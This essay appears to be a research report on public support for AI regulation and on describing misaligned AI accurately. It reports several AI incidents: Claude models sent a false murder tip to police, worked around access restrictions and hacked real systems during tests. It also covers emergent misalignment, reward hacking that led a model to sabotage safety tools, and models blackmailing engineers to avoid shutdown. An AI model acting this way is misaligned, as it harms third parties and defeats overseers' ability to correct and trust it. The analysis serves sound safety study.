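Sunstein thinks intent explains only part of why Americans supported strong action against terrorism more than strong action on climate change. He argues that people carry out a rough, intuitive cost-benefit analysis. Americans believed that fighting terrorism aggressively would help them soon and at an acceptable cost, while aggressive action on climate change would do little for them in the near future. Several habits distort this analysis. People judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, neglect how unlikely a frightening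 event is, respond to outrage and care too little about the distant future. Of these, only outrage depends much on having someone to blame, and people can be outraged at those who meant no harm, such as drunk drivers.

The two dangers differ in many ways besides intent. The attacks of 2001 gave everyone the same vivid example of terrorism, while climate change had no comparable event. Much of the benefit of cutting American emissions would go to people in other countries or to later generations. The costs aren't quite comparable either, because voters never agreed to the full price of the war in advance, and its supporters also gave reasons other than terrorism.

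AI misalignment, like climate change, has no villain, but it differs in that the harm could be sudden and Americans would be among the victims. Sunstein thought Americans would support significant action on climate change only if the costs seemed acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps a memorable incident, showed that they had much to gain fairly soon. Neither condition requires an enemy, so if he is right, people could support strict rules for an indifferent AI as long as the costs seemed acceptably low or the danger seemed close.

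### Nearly everyone wants rules

Most Americans seem to consider AI safety rules a small burden. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% opposed it. Guardrails for AI systems were very important to 74% and somewhat important to another 17%.

The question about standards is better than most because it includes a drawback, slower development. But that is hardly a sacrifice for someone who expects AI to do more harm than good in their daily life, as 53% did in the same poll. To find out what people would give up, a pollster could ask whether they would accept the same standards if they delayed medicines or let Chinese companies take the lead.

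Support falls as the measures get stricter. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. In it, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Most people want standards, a smaller majority opposes superintelligence and a minority wants a halt, but this ranking is rough because the two surveys asked different groups different questions.

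Support for standards is at 86%, so presenting the threat as malicious could raise it by at most 14 points. If the gap in fear between hostile and indifferent threats affects policy, we are more likely to see it in how strict people want the rules to be or how much they care about them.

### Choosing between packages of rules

A conjoint experiment makes people choose between packages, so they have to give up one thing to get another, whereas in a poll they can say yes to every sensible-sounding rule. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

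Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. For example, someone might have to choose between a national safety rule written by technology firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

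People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap understates how much people preferred safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety roughly 60% of the time, which is a clear preference but much less lopsided than 86% to 9%.

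The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was too small to be statistically reliable. Left-right ideology made no difference to it. People with high incomes, high education levels and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, which could matter if legislators mostly listen to them.

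Respondents who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly, as did those who found its consequences for society unpredictable. The second result is mildly encouraging for anyone explaining misalignment, since an AI can be unpredictable without being hostile. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured these beliefs and did not vary them, so people who already wanted strict rules may have been more inclined to call AI unpredictable.

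### Fear makes people want stricter rules

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), a German study, looked more closely at the effects of fear of losing control. It used a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. 49% thought the EU's planned rules were appropriate, 32% not strict enough and 11% too strict.

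The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one answer to another means that knowing the first helps to predict the second. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data. It found an arrow from the fear that AI will become uncontrollable to opinions about the EU rules, and another from those opinions to support for legal requirements, but none directly from the fear to the support.

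The first column of percentages below comes from the study. The second is a rough estimate made by combining the study's figures, assuming that fear affects support only through opinions about the EU rules.

| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | EU rules are not strict enough | Wants legal requirements (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 88% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 89% |
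| Somewhat agree | 28% | 90% |
| Strongly agree | 48% | 91% |

People who strongly fear losing control of AI are nearly three times as likely to think the rules are too weak as people who don't fear it at all. They are hardly any more likely to want rules, because almost everybody does. So a message that made people more afraid of uncontrollable AI might make them want much stricter regulation without changing the share who support regulation.

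Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions about the EU rules, but only 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The larger figure is presumably a share of the differences that the network can predict. It can't be a share of all the differences between individuals. By the study's own percentages, fear explains less than 10% of those, since over a third of the most fearful people still thought the rules were appropriate.

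The direction of causation is also uncertain. The researchers ruled out some causal directions in advance, and a single survey can't show whether fear makes people want stricter rules or weak rules make people afraid. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU regulation, so many were judging a law they knew almost nothing about. Voting intention and recent exposure to news about AI also helped predict support for legal requirements. Among left-wing voters, 94% wanted them, compared with 88% of right-wing voters.

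### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics worry that frightening people about rogue AI will reduce support for rules against harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments at the University of Zurich that tested part of this, with 10,800 people recruited in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

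The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

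This is good evidence that one kind of worry doesn't displace another, at least right after people read a few headlines. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. People can worry about both, but legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

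For policy, the most useful finding would be whether the headlines changed what people wanted governments to do. The researchers asked about support for AI governance and about signing a petition for responsible AI development. But in the body of the article, they report only how capable people thought AI was of causing each outcome, how likely they thought the outcome was and how large they thought its impact would be.

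### Matching the remedy to the threat

Someone can want strict AI rules and still want the wrong ones. A poisoner who uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a reservoir and an AI that falsifies arsenic readings at a water treatment plant both endanger drinking water, but some measures would help against only one of them.

| Measure | Poisoner with a chatbot | AI at the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
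| Check who may use powerful systems | Could keep him out | Little effect, because its users are legitimate |
| Punish people who use AI to do harm | Could deter him | No effect, because no user wants the harm |
| Test whether a system will help to plan an attack | Could reveal the problem before release | No effect |
| Test whether a system deceives its operators | No effect | Could reveal the problem, unless the AI behaves better during tests |
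| Slow down development | Delays more capable chatbots but leaves him the existing ones | Gives researchers more time to find and fix the problem |

Misuse therefore calls mainly for limits on access and penalties for users, while misalignment calls for testing, standards and perhaps slower development. But independent standards could require tests for both misuse and misalignment, so someone who fears either threat could support them.

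The public doesn't seem to make this distinction, or at least pollsters have given people little chance to make it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI, yet 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. So more than half of those more worried about misuse (at least 29% of all adults) favoured a remedy that suits misalignment better. Perhaps they thought slower development would protect them from both, or just wanted less AI.

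The other studies don't show whether people who fear misuse want different rules from people who fear losing control. Lundgren and Tallberg described their safety proposals as protection from "AI harms" without saying whether people or machines would cause them. In the German survey, respondents who saw AI as a risk explained why in their own words, but the later analysis grouped misuse with inadequate regulation.

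If voters want "guardrails" and don't mind which, a government can satisfy them with prison sentences for people who make malicious deepfakes, without addressing misalignment. Someone explaining misalignment should probably say which rules would help, because listeners may not work it out from the nature of the threat.

There is also some evidence that warnings make people less confident that testing can make AI systems safe. In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans had less confidence in testing after reading excerpts from articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. People who think testing doesn't work may support a halt instead, or they may decide that nothing can be done. The result is uncertain, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after the reading,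 in the same order for everyone, so some of the change may come from the questions. At least one of the questions was also about misuse, asking how far testing can prevent people from using a system for harmful purposes.

### Blaming the company

Even if people find it hard to be angry at an indifferent AI, they can easily be angry at the company that made it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said not much, and only 3% said a lot.

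Governments can act against companies without determining an AI's motives. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened a probe of safety incidents at AI companies in 2026. For such an agency, what a company promised and what it did to prevent harm matter far more than an AI's motives. The probe is weak evidence about public opinion, though, because regulators can investigate a company whether or not voters are angry with it.

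Several findings suggest that distrust of technology firms leads to support for regulation less often than we might expect. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who distrusted these firms were no more likely than others to think that AI requires regulation. Respondents only slightly preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, and they had no such preference for AI in the workplace. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms. People who distrust companies may also distrust governments, or they may support regulation for reasons unrelated to trust.

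Warnings about AI also don't automatically shift blame to its makers. Before and after people read an article, Hou and colleagues gave them short stories about harm involving AI and asked them to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. The articles about catastrophe made people think worse of AI's effect on society, but the results suggested little or no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users or developers.

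People may also hold an organisation less responsible when an algorithm does the harm. Participants in experiments by Bigman and colleagues thought a company less legally liable for discrimination when an algorithm, rather than a person, had turned women down. Distrust of AI companies is widespread, but people can distrust a company's leaders in general and still hesitate to find the company guilty of a particular wrong. The participants were rating liability for *intentional* discrimination, and a company plausibly intends less of what its software does than of what its managers do. They might have judged negligence just as strictly when an algorithm was involved, and negligence is closer to what the makers of a misaligned AI would be guilty of.

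Even so, the result suggests a weakness in relying on blame. A company whose AI has done harm can say, usually truthfully, that nobody told the system to do it. A law that punishes only intended harm would then leave the company unpunished, and the public might accept this. Laws that require tests before release, or that make companies pay for harm whether or not they intended it, avoid this problem.

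Blaming greedy executives for the trouble with AI can also lead people to think that better executives would solve it. But misalignment doesn't depend on anyone's bad character, so honest and careful people could also build a system that learned to falsify its readings. Anger at companies is a good reason to demand independent tests, since people we distrust shouldn't mark their own work, but it is a poor guide to what to test for.

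### Popular rules and other priorities

Americans' support for regulation had little to do with the issues they said mattered most in the November 2026 midterm elections. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues. The economy was also a leading issue before the election, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) and Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well above AI. This fits Jain's finding that only 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues.

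The weaker fear of indifferent threats doesn't seem to explain this, because the economy usually has no villain to vote against either, and it came first. People feel living costs every week and can blame whoever is in office. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include professional campaigners, write that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. Two of the barriers they list would be just as much of a problem if the AI were hostile: people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in grasping exponential growth.

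Voters did react strongly to one AI issue, the building of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed having them built in their community. Data centres have no hostile intent, so people can clearly object to AI without seeing malice in it. This fits Sunstein's account well, because a data centre is close, the neighbours would notice its effects soon, and they seem to lose little by blocking it.

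But we shouldn't read too much into this opposition. People can tell a pollster they oppose something and still care more about the price of food. Respondents may also have been thinking of noise or electricity bills. A company that can't build in one town will probably build in another, which won't make its AI systems any safer.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

To find out whether the gap affects policy, researchers would need to vary an AI's motive, keep everything else the same and measure which policies people support. No published experiment seems to do this, though some come close.

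In the main part of their study, Hou and colleagues varied whether a text about AI used humanlike language. One version said that nobody understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to the mechanisms behind them. Among 718 readers, the wording had little or no effect on nearly everything the researchers measured, including responsibility, loss of control and confidence in safety testing. This suggests that writers can avoid humanlike words for accuracy without losing much of the audience's concern. But both versions were neutral explanations of how AI works that mentioned no harm or motive, and the researchers didn't ask about specific policies.

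The experiments with the fictional AI Corion measured support for cautious AI policy, but they varied whether the AI could act for itself, not whether it meant harm. Giner-Sorolla and Maitner varied motive and measured support for policies, but they studied threats from armed groups instead of machines. In their American experiment, hostility raised support for sending troops and lowered support for negotiation.

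That last result suggests that a hostile motive may have more effect on which measures people want than on how much action they want. People who picture an enemy may ask for weapons and retaliation, and might even welcome military AI to fight the hostile kind, while those who picture a dangerous machine may ask for inspections. If so, a campaigner who made AI sound malicious to close the gap would make people angrier, but they might then support measures that don't help against misalignment.

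The story about the treatment works could be used for such an experiment if participants also answered questions about policy. The researchers would have to keep the company's conduct the same in every version, and state each time that the AI has the same abilities and is just as likely to do harm again. Otherwise, participants might sensibly want stricter rules for the hostile AI. They would say whether they supported regulation, choose between testing, limits on access and penalties, and rank AI against issues such as living costs.

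If 86% of people supported standards for an indifferent AI and 89% for a hostile one, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would probably learn more from the choices between rules and from the ranking, where answers can vary more.

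## Saying accurately what a misaligned AI would be trying to do

A campaigner who makes AI sound malicious may win support for the wrong measures, and may also be telling people something false. The usual argument for worrying about misalignment is that a very capable system could, without any malice, pursue an ordinary goal, such as keeping a number low, in dangerous ways.

### The argument from indifference

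The argument has four steps:

1. A capable AI system pursues some goal, in the sense that it chooses actions for their results.
2. For most goals, the system is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and if nobody stops it.
3. The system gives weight to human interests only if its makers manage to build that in.
4. So a capable system with the wrong goal can do people great harm without hating them.

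The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for step 2 in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goal, even if nobody had designed it to. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. The best-known version of step 4 comes from Yudkowsky (2008), who wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

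Giving something no weight is worse than it sounds, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014). If a system's score depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose the AI at the treatment works can spend £100 a day, and its score depends only on the reported arsenic level. Each pound spent on filtering lowers the reported level by 1 unit, and each pound spent on falsifying the readings lowers it by 1.1 units. The best plan is to spend all £100 on falsification, which lowers the reported level by 110 units instead of 100. The townspeople lose all their protection for a 10% better score, and a system that wanted them ill could hardly have done worse. (If falsification became less effective the more the system did of it, the best plan might include some filtering.)

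Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the earlier arguments "primarily philosophical" and built mathematical models of them. In these models, an agent strips resources from places it doesn't care about whenever it gains more resources than it spends on taking them. The models show that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that real AI systems satisfy those assumptions.

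### Where the argument could fail

Many experts doubt step 1. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. One wrote that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". But step 1 doesn't require an inner drive, because a user can supply the goal, and companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks. The objection still has some force, because a goal that comes from a user and ends with the task is much less worrying than a lasting goal of the system's own, and nobody knows how often training will produce systems with lasting goals of their own.

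Step 2 has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and one that destroys itself to make way for a stronger AI with the same goal. These cases are odd and probably rare. A more serious problem for step 2 is that many goals take few resources to achieve. An AI that is translating a letter gains almost nothing from a second data centre, and trying to seize one would put the translation at risk.

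Defenders of step 2 can reply that almost any task fails if someone ends it early, so even a modest goal gives a system some reason to avoid being stopped. Russell proposes building systems that are unsure what people want. Such a system has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. But that reason weakens as the system becomes more certain, which is dangerous if it is mistaken about what they want.

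Critics also object that the argument exaggerates how ruthless goal-seeking systems are. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a university blog post, summarises Omohundro as claiming that goals always justify the means, so that a chess computer would threaten anything that stood between it and a win. Ordinary chess programs don't do this, but that is because they can only make chess moves, whereas an agent that can browse the web and run code has many more options. Hacking exercises are games too, and in 2026 several Claude models from the AI company Anthropic went beyond the game and attacked real computers.

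The obvious objection to step 3 is that AI companies do try to make their systems care about people, or at least act as if they did. Language models also learn from human writing, so the AI at the treatment works would surely know that the engineers wanted clean water. It could know this without giving it weight, as the mine's managers show. But training can make a system act on what it knows about people's wishes, and much of the time it does. Step 3 is most convincing if a system gives human interests either full weight or none, but real systems seem to fall somewhere in between.

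Step 4 is only that harm *can* follow. For a catastrophe, the system would also have to be strong enough to overcome people's defences, and people would have to fail to correct it in time. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. The usual reply is that a capable system would expect this and might behave well until it was hard to switch off. That is possible, but it makes the argument difficult to test, because good behaviour is then only weak evidence that a system is safe.

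### A false tip to the police

AI systems have already done unintended things in the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in which Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and got around limits on what they could reach. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

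In the case that got the most attention, on 18 July, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the website gave no description. The police found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

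Claude had a pointless task and a form to fill in, and it filled in the form. It would be absurd to call this an attack on a murder investigation, but we can't tell whether it was indifference or something closer to an accident. If Claude represented the form as real and gave no weight to the people who would read the tip, it was indifferent, like the mine's managers. If it treated the page as a practice exercise, the tip was closer to an accident, like the drilling company's. It isn't a clear case of persistence either, because Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

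### An attack that continued

More serious incidents took place in cybersecurity tests. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic examined four in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database.

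Anthropic said in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this largely on the models' own written reasoning, and later decided that the claim was too strong. To get evidence that didn't depend on what the model wrote about itself, Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the Mythos 5 record with different information in front of it. This is a good way to study motive, because a system that gives no weight to harm should carry on whether or not the harm is real, one that gives it a lot of weight should stop when harm looks likely, and one that wants harm should keep looking for ways to cause it.

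Mythos 5 mostly behaved like the first kind. Clearer signs that the targets were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was different. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

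"Indifferent" is roughly right but a little too strong, since an agent that gave harm no weight would have no reason to stop even when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's word, "recklessness", may be better. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Outside confirmation matters because Anthropic's own product did the damage, and the company has given the research organisation METR wide access for an independent investigation.

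Other incidents came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the rate for Mythos 5 at 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute wasn't sure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. That matters for judging the agents' motives, even though it makes no difference to the people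 they targeted.

In Anthropic's simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Recklessness seems to vary a lot between models, so an account of "what AI does" based on one incident is more accurate if it names the model.

### Why a confession proves little

When people ask an AI system why it did something, it usually answers. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) discusses users who accuse Claude of secretly sabotaging their projects, and argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A language model can produce a plausible apology for something it did by mistake or didn't do.

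The users had some reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had once planned to limit an earlier model's help with AI development without telling users. It dropped the plan after criticism. Even if that kind of sabotage had happened, the motive would have been the company's, not the model's.

Anthropic's researchers had similar trouble with Mythos 5. When they questioned the model about possible harm, it answered inconsistently, and it admitted more when they told it no outside observer would see its answers. A statement such as "I thought it was a simulation" may be true, but we need to check it against what the model does when the facts change.

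An AI's threat doesn't show that it hates anyone, just as an AI's apology doesn't show that it is sorry.

### Hostile words from a narrow lesson

Some AI models do produce hostile statements, and researchers can cause this by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. None of the examples expressed an opinion about people. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions. On eight selected questions, it gave answers they judged misaligned about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

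When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same flawed code did not make the model hostile, so the code alone can't have been the cause. The model seems to have learned something from the assistant harming a user who trusted it.

Edward Turner and colleagues produced similar effects in 2025 with bad medical advice and other harmful guidance, so the effect isn't limited to code. OpenAI researchers, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a pattern of activity inside a model that was linked to villainous characters in its training text. Strengthening the pattern made hostile answers more common. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the problem.

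These findings suggest that the narrow training made the model more likely to continue a conversation as a bad character would. They are much weaker evidence that the model had a settled wish to hurt people, because it still answered most questions normally, and a deep hatred of humanity would probably not disappear after a few hundred examples of good advice.

But calling it a character doesn't make it safe. If a model with access to email and a bank account acts like a villain, its victims lose as much money as they would to a real one. The research also suggests that AI systems can behave maliciously even if they have no feelings.

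In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model in real coding environments, where it learned to pass tests without doing the work. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The headline fairly calls the model's intent "dangerous", but the goal it quotes is a high score, which shows indifference rather than hatred. The researchers also found that the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which again suggests that it matters what sort of character the behaviour implies.

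### When indifference turns into opposition

Blackmail is a harder case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Like the extortionist who poisons the water, a blackmailing AI counts as hostile because its plan fails if the engineer isn't afraid.

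A misaligned AI might start out indifferent to people but work against them if they got in its way. The usual slogan, that it would merely be indifferent, leaves out the second part. If step 2 is right, a system may come to treat the people who could stop it as obstacles, and some of its plans may require deceiving or weakening them. It would oppose them only because they threatened its goal.

The blackmail doesn't prove that this will happen, because the scenarios were fictional and the behaviour may have had a simpler cause. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and considers the problem fixed in newer models. If Anthropic is right, the models were repeating a familiar story, not working out that a shutdown would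 prevent them from reaching their goals. Writing about dangerous AI could then contribute to the problem, although any one article is a tiny part of the text a model learns from.

### How far the experts disagree

Experts disagree about nearly every step of the argument. Field cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field also cites a large AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%.

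Field's own results show where the disagreements lie. The group averages run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
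| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

At least 20% of the experts must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them. These views are compatible, since someone can think a 2% risk deserves attention and still think 50% is an exaggeration. So a campaigner shouldn't quote the 77% as the share who expect a disaster.

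Some experts seem to be rejecting a different argument from the four-step one. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one named the idea that AI will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another said the pressing danger was evil corporations, not evil AI. Neither answer addresses an AI that does harm while pursuing some other goal.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about the subject. Reading a short text had no clear effect on participants' views,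 although that was a weak test.

The survey was small, and it is better evidence that experts disagree than of how many hold each view. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field also attended. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds about whether AI systems stay within their tasks.

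### Sorting the statements

The table sorts statements someone might make to the public about a misaligned AI's motives. "Well supported" means real cases or repeated experiments support the statement, and "disputed" means informed people have serious arguments on both sides. "Unsupported" means the available evidence gives no good reason to believe it.

| Statement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
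| "It may harm people while pursuing something else." | Well supported | AI agents have already done this on a small scale. Whether the harm could be catastrophic is disputed. |
| "AI agents sometimes work around restrictions to finish a task." | Well supported | Anthropic has documented it in several models. |
| "Training an AI to do one bad thing can make it hostile in other conversations." | Well supported | Several research teams have produced the effect, though not in every model or on every question. |
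| "Most advanced AIs would seek power and resist being switched off." | Disputed | It depends on their goals and on how people train them. |
| "It would give human interests no weight." | Disputed | Existing models seem to give them some weight, but sometimes too little. |
| "A misaligned AI will probably wipe us out." | Disputed | Experts' estimates run from nearly 0 to 99%. |
| "It hates us." | Unsupported | Hostile text and blackmail have simpler explanations, and the real incidents involved assigned tasks. |
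| "It has no feelings, so it can't be dangerous." | Unsupported | A system can do harm, and even act like a villain, whether or not it feels anything. |
| "It admitted what it was really after." | Unsupported | A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence unless its behaviour fits. |

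## Choosing and testing an honest message

A well-supported statement about an AI's motives can still mislead people or fail to interest them. Anyone explaining misalignment has to choose which features of the problem to put first, which researchers call framing. A writer can frame the danger in very different ways using only true statements.

### Five kinds of message

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
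| Villain | "A rogue AI could decide to poison your water." |
| Analogy | "Builders don't hate ants, but they will pour concrete over an anthill that is in the way. An advanced AI might treat us like that." |
| Negligent company | "The company knew its AI might falsify the arsenic readings, and sold it to your town anyway." |
| Mechanism | "An AI whose job is to keep the reported arsenic level low might falsify the readings, because that is easier than filtering the water." |
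| Real incident | "In July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder." |

A message that casts AI as a villain should make people angriest, if they react to AI as Giner-Sorolla and Maitner's participants reacted to hostile armed groups. But it leaves people with the false belief that the AI hates us, and perhaps also that an AI without hatred would be safe. Readers may imagine a villain even when the text doesn't contain one. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, the 97 participants used more humanlike language to describe a chatbot after reading articles about catastrophic risk. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, although the Bayes factor they report (2.7) is usually considered weak.

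Analogies help because people understand unfamiliar things through familiar ones, as *From tools to thieves* (2025) explains. Comparing an AI's indifference to us with our indifference to ants should make people uneasy rather than angry. The analogy gets indifference right, but it suggests that an AI would hardly notice us, though an AI that people can switch off has a reason to watch them closely. It also assumes that the AI would be as far above us as we are above ants.

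The story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat, should make people wary of giving a powerful system a careless goal. It also suggests that a better-worded wish would have saved him, but an AI can learn a goal in training that nobody specified. And nothing in the story resists Midas when he gives up his gift, while an AI might resist being shut down.

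The negligent company message should also make people angry, but at someone who can respond. Many people already distrust AI developers; in a June 2025 survey of five countries, 42% thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an argument by Johnson and Verdicchio that an AI system includes people as well as software, and that debates about AI risk can mistake human autonomy for the machine's. On that view, this message may be the most accurate of the five. It can still leave people thinking that better executives would solve the problem. The example in the table is also a serious accusation that needs evidence about what a real company knew.

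Explaining the mechanism should produce more understanding and less fear, but it can make the AI sound merely stupid and the fault easy to fix.

A real incident makes the danger easy to imagine, so people may overestimate how often similar incidents happen. Or they may decide that the whole problem is trivial because the false tip ended up in a spam folder.

For accuracy, the best message seems to be a real incident followed by an explanation of the mechanism behind it. The incident shows that AI systems do behave in misaligned ways, and explaining the mechanism helps the reader know what to expect in other cases. It is much less clear whether this message would also persuade the most people.

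### Jobs, children and extinction

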